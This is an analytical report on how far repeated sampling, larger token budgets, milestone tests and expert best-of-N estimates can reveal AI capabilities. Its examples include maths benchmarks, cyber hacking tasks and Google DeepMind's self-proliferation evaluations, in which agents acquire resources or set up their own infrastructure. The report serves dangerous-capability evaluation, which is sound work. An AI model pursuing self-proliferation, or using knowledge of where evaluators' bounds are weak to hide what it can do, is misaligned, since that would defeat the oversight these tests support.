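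One attempt in this study could therefore contain many tries. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting raised the share of questions solved by 25.2 percentage points when the model knew whether it had been right and by 9.3 points when it didn't. In the second condition, a model that solved a question often had no way to tell which of its answers was correct. The scores are a reasonable guide to what a model can produce, but they can overstate what a user without a verifier would get from it.

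The FrontierMath gain is relevant to Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate, which also allowed about a million tokens per attempt. Raising the limit to ten million added an average of 11.7 percentage points, or about one and a half of the 12 problems, though the gain varied widely between models. The problems came from the public part of the benchmark, so newer models may have seen some of them in training. GPT-5, the main model in Epoch AI's study, was one of the two models whose results levelled off before the new limit, so a larger budget would probably have helped it less than it helped later models.

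### Which results were still improving at the largest budget

For every model and benchmark, McFadyen and colleagues drew a curve of the share of attempts that had succeeded by each token count. They measured its slope over the last doubling of the budget:

slope at the limit = (score at full budget − score at half budget) / log₁₀ 2

A curve counted as nearly flat if its slope was below one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. By this rule, all six models were still improving on Terminal-Bench at ten million tokens, and all ten were still improving on the short hacking tasks at 50 million. All six had levelled off on HealthBench by 16,000 tokens. The results on FrontierMath, Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro were mixed.

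On The Last Ones, three of the five models were still completing more steps at 100 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest, had levelled off at a low score, and the newer version of Mythos Preview had levelled off at a high one. AISI had found that the earlier version of Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens.

A curve counts as rising if it improves by just 0.3 points over the last doubling, which is easy to achieve when the sample is small. On The Last Ones, five runs of 32 steps make 160 steps, so one extra step in one run adds 0.6 points, which is enough. A single late solution is also enough on FrontierMath. The results for the short hacking tasks deserve more confidence because AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports large late gains there. About 8% of AISI's tasks had no solution until the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens.

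### Reach, efficiency and reliability

A newer model can score higher because it solves new tasks, because it solves the old ones with fewer tokens and so finishes in time, or because it solves them more consistently. McFadyen and colleagues measured each of these separately:

- **Reach** is the share of tasks that the model solves in at least two attempts.
- **Efficiency** is the number of output tokens it needs to solve a task within its reach.
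- **Reliability** is the share of attempts that succeed on a task within its reach.

They fitted the same kind of equation to each measure:

outcome = a + b × generation + c × easiness + d × (generation × easiness)

"Generation" is the model's release date, scaled so that the oldest and newest models on a benchmark are one unit apart. The coefficient b is therefore the estimated difference between them on a task of average difficulty. "Easiness" depends on how often the models solve the task. The efficiency equation uses the base-10 logarithm of the token count, so the table shows its coefficient converted to a percentage.

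| Benchmark | Reach (points) | Tokens per solved task | Reliability (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | +63.1 | no clear change | +60.5 |
| Cyber CTFs | +48.8 | −75% | +21.8 |
| Terminal-Bench | +24.8 | −33% | +14.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +18.8 | no clear change | +22.3 |
| HealthBench Hard | +9.7 | −49% | no clear change |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +3.5 | −19% | +10.2 |

McFadyen and colleagues conclude that newer generations improved mainly through reach and reliability. Reach rose on all six benchmarks and reliability on five, while efficiency clearly improved on only four. But reach is measured in percentage points and efficiency as a percentage reduction in tokens, so the table cannot show which mattered more on a given benchmark. Part of the very large 75% reduction on the hacking tasks reflects which tasks each model could solve, but even on the 27 tasks that every model solved,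 the newest model needed about 60% fewer tokens than the oldest.

On FrontierMath, Terminal-Bench and the hacking tasks, reach grew most on the harder problems. This is partly because of how the method defines difficulty. A task counts as easy if most models usually solve it, so a newer model has little room to do better.

The definition of reach is a bigger problem for identifying what sampling missed. McFadyen and colleagues required two successes for a task to count as within reach, to exclude lucky ones, but with so few attempts the rule also excludes many tasks that a model can solve fairly often. The table shows the chance that a task counts as within reach.

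| True success rate per attempt | 5 attempts | 10 attempts | 300 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 80% |
| 5% | 2% | 9% | practically certain |
| 10% | 8% | 26% | practically certain |
| 20% | 26% | 62% | practically certain |
| 50% | 81% | 99% | practically certain |

Suppose an older model solves a hacking task in 10% of attempts and a newer one in 60%. With five attempts each, the older model would probably succeed at most once and the newer one at least twice, so the task would count as newly reached even though only reliability had changed. Given a few hundred attempts, an older model might also have solved tasks that first came within reach of a newer one. The study's finding that reach grew therefore doesn't establish whether heavy sampling of the older models would have previewed most of the gains or none of them.

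McFadyen and colleagues left The Last Ones out of this analysis because it is a single task. Under their rule, Kimi K3's one complete run would not have been enough to count the range as within its reach.

### One long attempt or ten short ones

Zhai and colleagues' pass@(k,T) measured attempts and turns separately. McFadyen and colleagues asked a related question, how best to divide a fixed number of tokens among attempts. They compared one attempt using the whole budget with ten attempts using a tenth each, and counted a task as solved if any attempt solved it. The table gives the average percentage of tasks solved at the largest budget, and the total budget at which ten attempts began to do better than one.

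| Benchmark | One long attempt | Ten short attempts | Ten do better from about |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Hard | 50.1 | 78.4 | 23,000 tokens |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7 | 60.6 | 219,000 |
| Terminal-Bench | 65.7 | 72.0 | 5–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3 | 70.1 | 23–30 million |
| FrontierMath | 62.5 | 65.3 | 9–10 million |

Ten short attempts helped least on the three benchmarks with a persistent environment, where the agent's files and earlier changes stay in place from turn to turn. McFadyen and colleagues infer that splitting the token budget helps only when each attempt still has enough tokens to make progress. An agent repairing software has to find its way around the code and run the tests before it can fix anything. Each new attempt starts from a clean copy, so the agent has to repeat this work, and with a tenth of the tokens it may run out before it gets to the hard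 part. Questions without tools require little preparation, and a fresh start gives the model a chance to try a different approach.

The HealthBench figure is probably too high. Another language model grades the answers, and its scores are noisy. Compared with two stronger models, it scored 17% of answers more than 0.2 too high and 18% more than 0.2 too low, on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 1. Keeping the best of ten attempts favours the answers the grader scored too generously. McFadyen and colleagues argue that such errors cancel out, but that applies to an average, not to the best of ten. Humanity's Last Exam doesn't have this problem, since the same grader accepted only one of 2,186 wrong answers there.

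Newer models gained less from splitting the budget on all five benchmarks. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 solved fewer problems in ten short attempts than in one long one. The differences for individual models are uncertain because there were only 12 problems, but the direction matters for evaluators who want to predict later models' capabilities at low cost. If they shorten each attempt to fit more into the same budget, they may cut off the long runs in which the newest models perform best. Ten full-length attempts would avoid this but cost ten times as much.

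McFadyen and colleagues did not include the cyber benchmarks in this comparison, but the late solutions in AISI's hacking tasks suggest what the result would have been. On the 8% of tasks solved only after 10 million tokens, none of several attempts had succeeded by that point. AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so each further gain of that size takes about twice as many additional tokens as the one before.

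The security company Irregular, which worked with AISI on these tests, proposes deciding when to stop by measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost falls at first as longer runs start to succeed, then rises once most of the extra tokens go to runs that can no longer succeed. The best budget is the one with the lowest cost per success. The measure is undefined if no attempt has succeeded, so an evaluator could not have used it to choose a budget for Claude Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones.

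## Open mathematical problems: research steps that sampling rarely produces

AISI's simulated network attack has a fixed end point, and software can detect when an agent reaches it. An unsolved mathematical problem is much harder to score because it has no answer key, and checking a proposed proof can take an expert weeks. Every attempt at a proof will fail if the statement is false, and even a true statement may need an idea so unlikely that it never appears in as many attempts as an evaluator can run. AI systems nonetheless began to solve such problems in 2026, a few at first and then, if OpenAI's claims hold up, hundreds at once.

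### The cost of checking proofs

A script can check answers to the problems in FrontierMath's Tiers 1–4, but most open problems require a proof that someone has to read. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes the refereeing this required in the second round of First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on problems whose authors have solved them but never published the solutions. Four systems tried ten problems and produced 39 submissions. Thirty expert referees graded them, with two or three assigned to each submission, which makes roughly 80 to 120 reports. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade.

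That was about one attempt per system and problem. Measuring pass@100 the same way would require referees to write at least 8,000 reports on 4,000 proofs, and to start again for every new model. The work of checking proofs therefore limits k long before the cost of running the model does.

An AI grader could read the proofs first, but it helps less when correct proofs are rare. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 is correct, and the grader accepts every correct proof and rejects 98% of the wrong ones. The expert then receives about 20 wrong proofs for every correct one. If only one attempt in 100,000 is correct, the expert receives about 2,000 wrong proofs for every correct one.

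Outside mathematics, even the standard for success can be a matter of judgement. For example, an evaluator might give an agent the research question behind an unpublished paper and ask the paper's authors to judge the result. They know the question well, but they can't be expected to read a hundred attempts. An agent might also do all the engineering and still fail at the research, in which case an evaluator who tested only the engineering would overestimate the agent's ability.

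### FrontierMath Erdős

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026, nearly all posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose them from the 652 still unsolved. He looked for the most interesting and difficult ones, where a human solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. A model can solve a conjecture by either proving or disproving it. Epoch AI requires formal proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step, so it doesn't need referees.

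Each model had one attempt per conjecture, limited to $300 and 72 hours of working time. It had no internet access but could search an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 solved none.

Astra also disproved a third conjecture in the same run, for $405, but Adamczewski and Bloom left that solution out because it cost more than $300. Astra had a larger budget than intended because OpenAI had not yet published its prices, so Epoch AI had charged its tokens at GPT-5.6 Sol's rates, which turned out to be about half of Astra's.

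Epoch AI then made further attempts with Astra, varying the budget and the agent's setup. The table shows every conjecture that Astra solved in any attempt, including the benchmark run.

| Conjecture | Result | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
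| 548 | proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra also made two to five attempts at each of 56 other conjectures, and all 172 attempts failed. All the attempts together cost over $220,000. The benchmark run had already produced three of the five solutions, so most of that money went to finding the last two.

Astra solved two conjectures on every attempt and never solved most of the others, so its 3% score does not mean it had about a 3% chance on each one. More attempts helped only with the few conjectures it solved some of the time.

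### What the older models' failures could show

An evaluator can learn almost nothing about a model's chance of solving a particular conjecture from a single failure, which rules out only success rates above 95% at the usual 95% confidence level. An older model's 68 failures together put its average success rate below 4.3%. But Astra's official score was 2.9%, so the older models' scores of zero could not have shown that they were any worse than Astra. If Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol had been equally capable, Astra would have produced both solutions about a quarter of the time.

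The repeated attempts are much better evidence that Astra had improved. Excluding the benchmark attempts that first drew attention to conjectures 74 and 126, Astra solved conjecture 74 in all five attempts and conjecture 126 in all three, each time for less than $300. The four older models had each tried both conjectures once and failed. If all five models had the same chance of solving a given conjecture, a split this clean would occur one time in 126 for conjecture 74 and one time in 35 for conjecture 126. The variations in Astra's setup could explain some of the difference, but a larger token budget probably doesn't, because $300 bought about twice as many tokens for GPT-5.6 Sol as for Astra.

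The older models' results therefore gave no warning that a new model would solve conjecture 74 every time, though more attempts might have. If GPT-5.6 Sol had a 5% chance of solving it per attempt, 59 attempts would have had a 95% chance of at least one success and cost up to $17,700. But nobody knew in advance which conjecture to try, and 59 attempts at each of the 68 would have cost up to $1.2 million. Nobody ran that experiment, so these solutions count as missed capabilities only for an evaluator who could afford just one attempt per conjecture.

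Some of the zeros may also reflect the difficulty of writing proofs in Lean. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved another Erdős conjecture, about how many pairs of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Its proof was 18 pages long, but the later Lean version had 1.2 million lines, largely because Lean's standard library lacked a deep result the proof relied on. A model that found an argument like this in Epoch AI's test would have scored zero unless it could also write the formal version for $300.

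A model can score zero on a mathematical benchmark and still help solve an open problem. Adamczewski and Bloom mention that in July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, a famous open problem in algebra, and said he had discovered it with Claude Fable 5. The same model then solved none of the benchmark's 68 conjectures.

Announced successes have the opposite defect, because they leave out the failures. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results on long-standing open problems. Willison (2026) notes that an internal version of Astra produced them for less than $2,000 each, but that OpenAI did not disclose how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. An evaluator could tell from this that Astra sometimes solved such problems, but could not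 estimate how often.

Astra's failures soon proved a poor guide to which conjectures would be solved. The benchmark's results page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), lists 17 of the 68 conjectures as solved by 29 October. Astra had solved five of them by September, which leaves 12. Astra had attempted at most seven of those 12 only once, so at least five were among the 56 on which it had failed two to five times.

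After two failed attempts, the success rate per attempt could still be as high as 78%, and after five, as high as 45%. Astra might have solved some of these conjectures with a few more attempts, as it did with 548 and 571. If each attempt has a one-in-three chance of success, three attempts all fail 30% of the time. Some of the later solutions may also exist only as ordinary written proofs, which the benchmark would not have accepted. But many of the later solutions came from another OpenAI model, which had also produced hundreds of other results.

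### OpenAI's October manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems and used one fixed procedure for most of them.

OpenAI says the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, its most powerful consumer service. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, citing *Scientific American*, says that nearly all the results came from a single agent answering a single prompt. If so, most did not depend on running many agents in parallel, although OpenAI has not said how many times it tried each problem.

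The evidence for the results varies widely, and most of the 372 problems had no complete formal proof. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI claims full solutions to 63% of the problems and special-case solutions to another 27%. They count complete Lean proofs for 42%. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) gives a lower figure of 127 problems, or 34%, perhaps because it counts partial formalizations differently.

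Lean verifies that a formal proof establishes its formal statement, but a person still has to check that the statement matches the original problem. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet done this for the formalized results.

The match is easiest to check when the statement is short. One of the most striking results concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis says that all the nontrivial zeros have real part 1/2. The manuscript claims that none has a real part above 7/8. Previous work had excluded zeros only from a region near real part 1 that narrows as the imaginary part grows. The formal statement is nine lines long and uses the standard Lean definition of the function, and someone outside OpenAI has repeated the check. This makes it one of the best-supported major claims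 in the collection. However, OpenAI says the result did not come from the standard procedure, so it may have taken far more than three hours of computing.

By contrast, the collection's answer to a version of Hilbert's tenth problem depends on two other new results from the same release. The problem is whether any algorithm can decide which equations have solutions in fractions. The argument fails if either result is wrong, and nobody had confirmed either when Leech and colleagues wrote.

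OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day of their release because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The blogger thezvi says in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that none of the three had a Lean proof. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, with changes ranging from repaired proofs to an updated citation, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

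Experts had read only a small part of the collection, so the very low withdrawal rate, three out of 722, is weak evidence about how many errors remain. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant, and only one had a formal proof. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still put the share of main results with a Lean proof at about 42%. In the same article, Andrew Sutherland of MIT says he expects most of the proofs to be correct or repairable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

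The share of problems the model solved may be higher or lower than 9% (372 of 4,000). OpenAI published the results it judged significant enough, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, so the model may have solved other problems. Some of the published solutions are also partial or wrong. OpenAI did not publish the list of problems the model failed to solve, although Sutherland has called for it.

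That list would also help to test sampling previews. Evaluators could run Astra or an older model many times on both the solved and the unsolved problems. If the sampled model's rare successes were mostly on problems that the new model solved, evaluators could have used repeated sampling to predict which problems would soon be solved. Without the list, they can only check whether the older model could have solved the problems whose solutions were published.

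The step that earlier attempts lacked was sometimes a known technique. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes a trick he has used several times, which replaces a geometric space with an object from ergodic theory, the study of systems that evolve over time. He found this trick, and two papers that used it, in the model's solutions to two problems he considers as far apart as they could be. A model may be able to use a technique well and still be very unlikely to try it on an unrelated problem. Until it does, its failed attempts may not show how close it is to a solution.

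### Searches that build on earlier attempts

Repeated sampling has also produced new mathematics, in systems that reuse their best attempts. FunSearch, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, uses a language model to write a short program that constructs a mathematical object. An evaluator runs the program and scores the object. The system keeps the programs that score well, includes some of them in the next prompt, and prompts the model to write a better version. It keeps the programs in separate groups so that the search doesn't settle too early on one approach.

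One of FunSearch's targets was the cap set problem, which is to find the largest set of points in a certain grid with no three on a line. In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a set of 512 points, while the largest previously known had 496. The language model it used was weak by today's standards.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, applied the same idea to longer programs with stronger models. It found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method known since 1969. A version without the evolutionary step, in which every attempt began from the same initial program, did worse on both problems tested.

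Feedback can make such a difference because it lets a system build on partial progress. Suppose a new result requires four successive improvements, and the model has a 1% chance of making each one when given the previous ones. An independent attempt has to make all four, so only about one in 100 million succeeds. If the system keeps each improvement and starts the next attempts from there, it needs about 100 attempts per improvement, or 400 in total. These attempts are not independent, so the formula for pass@k does not apply.

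Partial credit provided the same kind of information in the Manufactoria experiment, but here the search uses it without changing the model. An evaluator may therefore learn little from a thousand independent failures about what even the current model could achieve in a feedback loop. The calculation also depends on the score rising with each improvement. If only the finished result earns points, the search cannot select partial improvements and does no better than independent attempts.

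Few research problems have a score like that. Adamczewski and Bloom discuss two benchmarks of open problems, HorizonMath and *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, which are restricted to objects that are hard to find but easy to check. These include graphs with special properties, exact formulas for known numerical values, and better solutions to optimization problems. Code also qualifies when a machine can test its correctness and measure its speed. Most open problems don't qualify because solving them requires a proof of a general statement. In OpenAI's October collection, Leech and colleagues count only 78 counterexamples among the 372 problems.

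The checks can also fail. In July 2026, Epoch AI removed two problems from *FrontierMath: Open Problems* because their verifiers could not recognize correct solutions reliably enough. Epoch also estimates that between 10% and 40% of the benchmark's problems have no solution of the required kind. If a model repeatedly fails on a problem, it might not be good enough, or no such solution might exist.

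Lean covers far more of mathematics, since it can check a proof of any statement that someone can formalize. But its final verdict is pass or fail. It can confirm an intermediate result that an agent has proved, but not whether that result brings the agent closer to the goal. Adamczewski and Bloom cite a study by Tsoukalas and colleagues, who ran a proof-searching agent on 353 formal statements of Erdős problems and their variants. The agent resolved nine statements from seven problems, but unambiguously solved only four of the problems. Of the other three, it settled two of the three parts of one and only a variant of another, and its result on the third depended on how one reads the word "density" in the question.

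Conjecture 1, which Astra disproved, is a problem where a score can guide a search but the search can't reach the answer. The conjecture concerns sets of n positive whole numbers in which no two different selections add up to the same total. The powers of two from 1 to 2^(n−1) form such a set, and its largest member is half of 2^n. Erdős conjectured that the largest member is always at least some fixed fraction of 2^n, however large the set. Mathematicians had found sets where this fraction was about 0.22. A system like FunSearch could have scored sets by this fraction and perhaps found slightly better ones. But no single set can refute the conjecture, because the conjecture could still hold with a smaller fixed fraction. Astra proved that the fraction can be made arbitrarily small, using an argument that doesn't show how large the sets have to be.

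## Milestone tests: what failures at each stage of a task can show

When an agent fails every complete run of a task, an evaluator can still test it on parts of the task. Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed two ways to do this in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024). One is to measure how often the agent gets through each stage, and the other is to measure how much help it needs from a person. Both produce an estimate of how likely the agent is to complete the task alone, even if that probability is too small to detect by repeated sampling.

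### Multiplying the success rates of the stages

The milestone method divides a task into stages that the agent has to complete in order. For each stage, the evaluator prepares the situation an agent would be in if it had finished everything before, starts the agent there, and counts how often it reaches the next milestone. The prepared state can come from a human-written solution, which Phuong and colleagues used, or from one of the agent's own successful runs at the previous stage. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, write the estimate as a product:

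P(complete success) = P(M₁) × P(M₂ | M₁) × … × P(Mₙ | Mₙ₋₁)

Here P(M₂ | M₁) is the chance of reaching the second milestone after reaching the first.

Suppose a task has two stages and the agent gets through each 5% of the time, so it completes the task once in 400 attempts on average. If an evaluator runs the whole task 100 times, there is a 78% chance that every run fails, and about 95 runs would end in the first stage, providing no information about the second. If the evaluator instead makes 100 attempts at each stage, about five should succeed at each, and the chance of no successes at a given stage is 0.6%. This takes about the same amount of work, because each attempt covers only part of the task. Højmark and colleagues prove that splitting a task in this way never increases the variance of the estimate, provided the agent has to pass every milestone to complete the task. In this example,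 the variance falls to about a tenth.

The method gives an upper bound on the chance of success even if the agent never passes a stage. Phuong and colleagues applied it to self-proliferation tasks, which test whether an agent can do things such as acquire resources or set up its own infrastructure. One task, "Implement paper", had four milestones. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) reports that two Google models, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra, each failed all ten unguided runs at every milestone. Phuong and colleagues reported that the chance of success in one complete trial was below 1 in 2,700.

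Their Bayesian calculation starts by assuming that every success rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely at each milestone. They then update on the ten failures at each one and find an upper bound that has a 97.5% probability of exceeding the product of the four rates. They would have needed nearly 10,000 failures in a row to get the same bound by running the whole task, starting from the same assumption about its success rate. They needed only 40 short runs because the method multiplies four small numbers, which is valid only if every successful run has to pass through all four milestones.

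### Measuring an expert's help in bits

Phuong and colleagues proposed a method called expert best-of-N for tasks that an agent can't complete even with milestones. Each time the agent has to act, the evaluator samples N responses from the model and sorts them from most to least probable. A human expert reads down the list and picks the first one that seems to make progress. The agent carries out that action, and the process repeats until the task ends.

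The further down the list the expert has to go, the more help the agent has received. If the expert picks the response in position i, the cost is

help = log₂(i(i + 1)) bits

Picking the first response adds 1 bit to the total, the second 2.6, the third 3.6 and the sixteenth 8.1. Phuong and colleagues estimate the probability of unaided success by starting at 1 and halving for every bit in the total, so a step where the expert picks the i-th response multiplies the estimate by 1/(i(i + 1)). If a task takes three steps and the expert picks the first response twice and then the third, the estimate is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/12, or 1 in 48.

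The fractions 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on add up to 1, so the formula can treat them as the chances that the useful response comes first, second, third and so on. But it uses the same chances for every step, however easy. If every possible response at a step would make progress, the true chance of progress is 100%, but the expert picks the first response and the formula gives 50%. For a task with ten such steps, the formula gives a 1 in 1,024 chance of success, even though the agent would always complete it.

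Højmark and colleagues show that no other conversion from bits to probabilities would solve this. Adding trivial steps, such as printing "hello world", to an easy task can raise its bit count to that of a hard task. The agent still usually completes the easy task and rarely completes the hard one, so no formula that uses only the bit count can give the correct probability for both.

### A check on tasks that agents can complete

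Højmark and colleagues tested the two methods on ten short tasks whose true success rates they could measure directly. The tasks involved writing code, working with files, or solving logic and mathematics problems, and each had two to eight milestones. The agents ran on GPT-4o or the weaker GPT-3.5. For each task, the researchers made 100 complete runs and 100 runs per milestone, starting each later stage from one of the agent's own successes at the previous stage.

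They graded the complete runs under two rules. The strict rule required the agent to submit the right result at every milestone, in order, while the other counted only the final answer. The table gives all results as percentages.

| Task | Milestones | All milestones right | Final answer right | Milestone estimate | Expert estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modify and rerun a program | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
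| Debug a program | 2 | 30 | 40 | 36.4 | 5.0 |
| Marathon pace | 2 | 20 | 25 | 17.6 | under 0.1 |
| Collatz sequence | 3 | 72 | 76 | 66.6 | 13.8 |
| Secret Santa | 3 | 38 | 48 | 31.7 | 1.7 |
| Scavenger hunt | 5 | 46 | 79 | 39.2 | 0.4 |
| Food sales | 2 | 73 | 95 | 76.9 | 5.5 |
| Fibonacci square | 3 | 27 | 29 | 24.8 | 1.7 |
| Freon volume | 2 | 58 | 91 | 55.6 | 0.2 |
| Repeated doubling | 8 | 96 | 96 | 95.2 | 0.4 |

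The milestone method worked well under the strict rule. For nine of the ten tasks, the measured success rate fell within the 97.5% interval around the estimate. The exception was the first task, where the interval's upper end was 0.3% and the agent succeeded in one of 100 runs. An agent with a true rate of 0.3% would do at least that well 26% of the time, so this miss may be due to chance.

When only the final answer counted, the milestone estimate was too low on all ten tasks, and on seven of them the measured rate was above the interval. On two of those seven, it was above by less than two percentage points, which is well within the noise of 100 complete runs. But chance can't explain the gap on the scavenger hunt, in which the agent has to solve a puzzle in each folder to find the next folder. In 33 of the 100 runs, the agent got the right final answer without submitting the right result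 at every earlier point, which the milestone method treats as impossible.

Agents can succeed without following the listed milestones because many tasks have several solutions. For example, an agent can fill in a crossword in any order, and a programmer can often start with any of several bugs. Højmark and colleagues chose tasks in which each stage depended strongly on the one before, so they expect larger errors on more open-ended work. The first task in the table gives reason to be especially cautious about upper bounds, because the method put the success rate at no more than 0.3% and the agent found the right final answer in three runs out of 100.

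Expert best-of-N did much worse. Its estimates were too low on every task and had little relation to the measured rates. In the repeated doubling task, the agent submits 1, doubles it, submits the result, and so on through eight milestones. The agent succeeded 96% of the time, but the expert estimate was 0.4% (1 in 256), which the formula gives when the expert picks the first response eight times in a row.

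Højmark and colleagues based the estimates on three runs per task, with 16 responses at each step, and left out runs that failed even with the expert's help. On harder tasks, leaving out failures could push the estimate the other way. Suppose only 1% of the model's responses at some step are useful. In most runs, none of the 16 responses helps, so the run fails and drops out of the average. In the remaining runs, the formula overestimates the 1% whenever the useful response is among the first nine. The bit count is therefore not a dependable lower bound on the success rate either.

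All ten tasks had measured success rates between 3% and 96%, so the experiment shows how the methods perform where ordinary sampling also works. Phuong and colleagues designed the methods for tasks with much lower success rates, which would take too many samples to measure directly.

### What a failed step erases

Even a correct bound on one complete trial does not limit what an agent can achieve over many attempts. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues show that this depends heavily on how much progress the agent loses when it fails. Their model is a chain of k milestones, with a budget of B attempted steps. Each attempt at a single milestone uses one step of the budget, whether it succeeds or fails. They compare two extreme rules:

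- **Restart:** every failure sends the agent back to the beginning of the task.
- **Progress kept:** a failure costs only the attempt, and the agent tries the same milestone again.

If the agent passes each milestone with the same small probability p, and completing the task within the budget remains unlikely, the chance of doing so is roughly

with restarts: B × p^k

with progress kept: (B × p)^k / k!

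Suppose an agent has a 0.2% chance of success at each of four milestones and a budget of 50 attempted steps. If each failure sends it back to the start, it needs four successes in a row. Such a sequence can start at any of the first 47 steps and has a probability of 0.002⁴, so the chance of completing the task is at most 47 × 0.002⁴, or about 7.5 in ten billion. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, it needs any four successes among its 50 attempts. There are 230,300 ways to place four successes, and the chance of completing the task is about 3.4 in a million. That is still small, but it is more than 4,500 times higher, even though the agent's ability at each milestone is the same.

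The same difference affects how much an evaluator can conclude from a record of failures. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues asked how many attempted steps they could certify from the "Implement paper" record, which has ten failures at each of four milestones. Certification required 97.5% confidence that the chance of completing the task was at most 1%.

Their method covers every combination of success rates under which 40 failures in a row would have at least a 2.5% chance. If all four rates are equal, they can be as high as 8.8%, though one could be higher if the others were lower. With restarts, the bound is then (B − 3) × 0.088⁴, which stays below 1% up to B = 169 attempted steps. A computer-assisted calculation that avoids some double counting extends this to 185. If progress is kept, the bound stays below 1% for only 10 steps.

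Beyond those limits, the results under the two rules diverge quickly. For 50 attempted steps, the same 40 failures still imply that the chance of completing the task is under 0.3% if every failure means a restart, but the chance could be as high as 65% if the agent keeps its progress.

Extra tests help much more under one rule than the other. The table shows how many attempted steps a record of failures certifies for a task with four milestones, at the same 1% risk and 97.5% confidence.

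| Failures at each milestone | Certified with restarts | Certified with progress kept |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 6 |
| 10 | 169 | 10 |
| 20 | 2,427 | 19 |
| 40 | 37,061 | 37 |

Observing twice as many failures at each stage roughly halves the highest success rate consistent with the results. If the agent has to restart after a failure, it needs four successes in a row, so halving each rate divides the risk by 16 and allows a budget of about 16 times as many attempts. If it keeps its progress, it can make up for a halved success rate by trying twice as often, so the certified budget only doubles. To cover a persistent agent that saves its work, an evaluator therefore needs a number of tests proportional to the number of attempts the agent might make.

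Real tasks fall between the two rules. An intruder who loses all access when a defender notices a mistake has to start again, while an agent writing software can save each working part. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also cover tasks with a few checkpoints, where a failure erases only the progress since the last checkpoint.

To benefit from saved progress, an agent has to recognize which results are worth saving. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a system that checks each result, keeps the first one that passes, and retries after a rejection. More retries make the system less likely to give up, but they don't make the results it accepts more accurate. A wrong result that passes the check can make everything after it wrong.

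If the check is good enough, however, saving progress can let a system reliably complete a task it would almost never complete in one run. Liu and colleagues give a hypothetical example with 100 steps and up to 12 attempts at each. The check rejects half of all results, and at most 0.02% of the results it accepts are wrong. The system then completes the task correctly more than 95% of the time and makes fewer than 200 attempts on average. If it couldn't save results, it would have to get all 100 steps right in one run, which would happen about once in 10^30 runs.

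### Whether prepared states match the ones an agent reaches

All of these calculations assume that success rates measured from prepared states apply to the states an agent reaches by itself, which Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call the transport assumption. Their bounds hold only if the agent's chance of passing a milestone never exceeds the rate the evaluator would measure from the prepared state, whatever the agent did before. The milestone runs don't test whether this condition holds.

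The assumption can fail in either direction. A prepared state often lacks the failed commands and half-finished files that the agent would have left behind. In the running-total experiments of Sinha and colleagues, models that answered without first reasoning did worse after mistakes, and even with an error-free record they were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start. A prepared state with a clean or short history could therefore make a late stage look too easy. This error would overstate the agent's ability, which is acceptable for an evaluator who wants an upper bound on risk.

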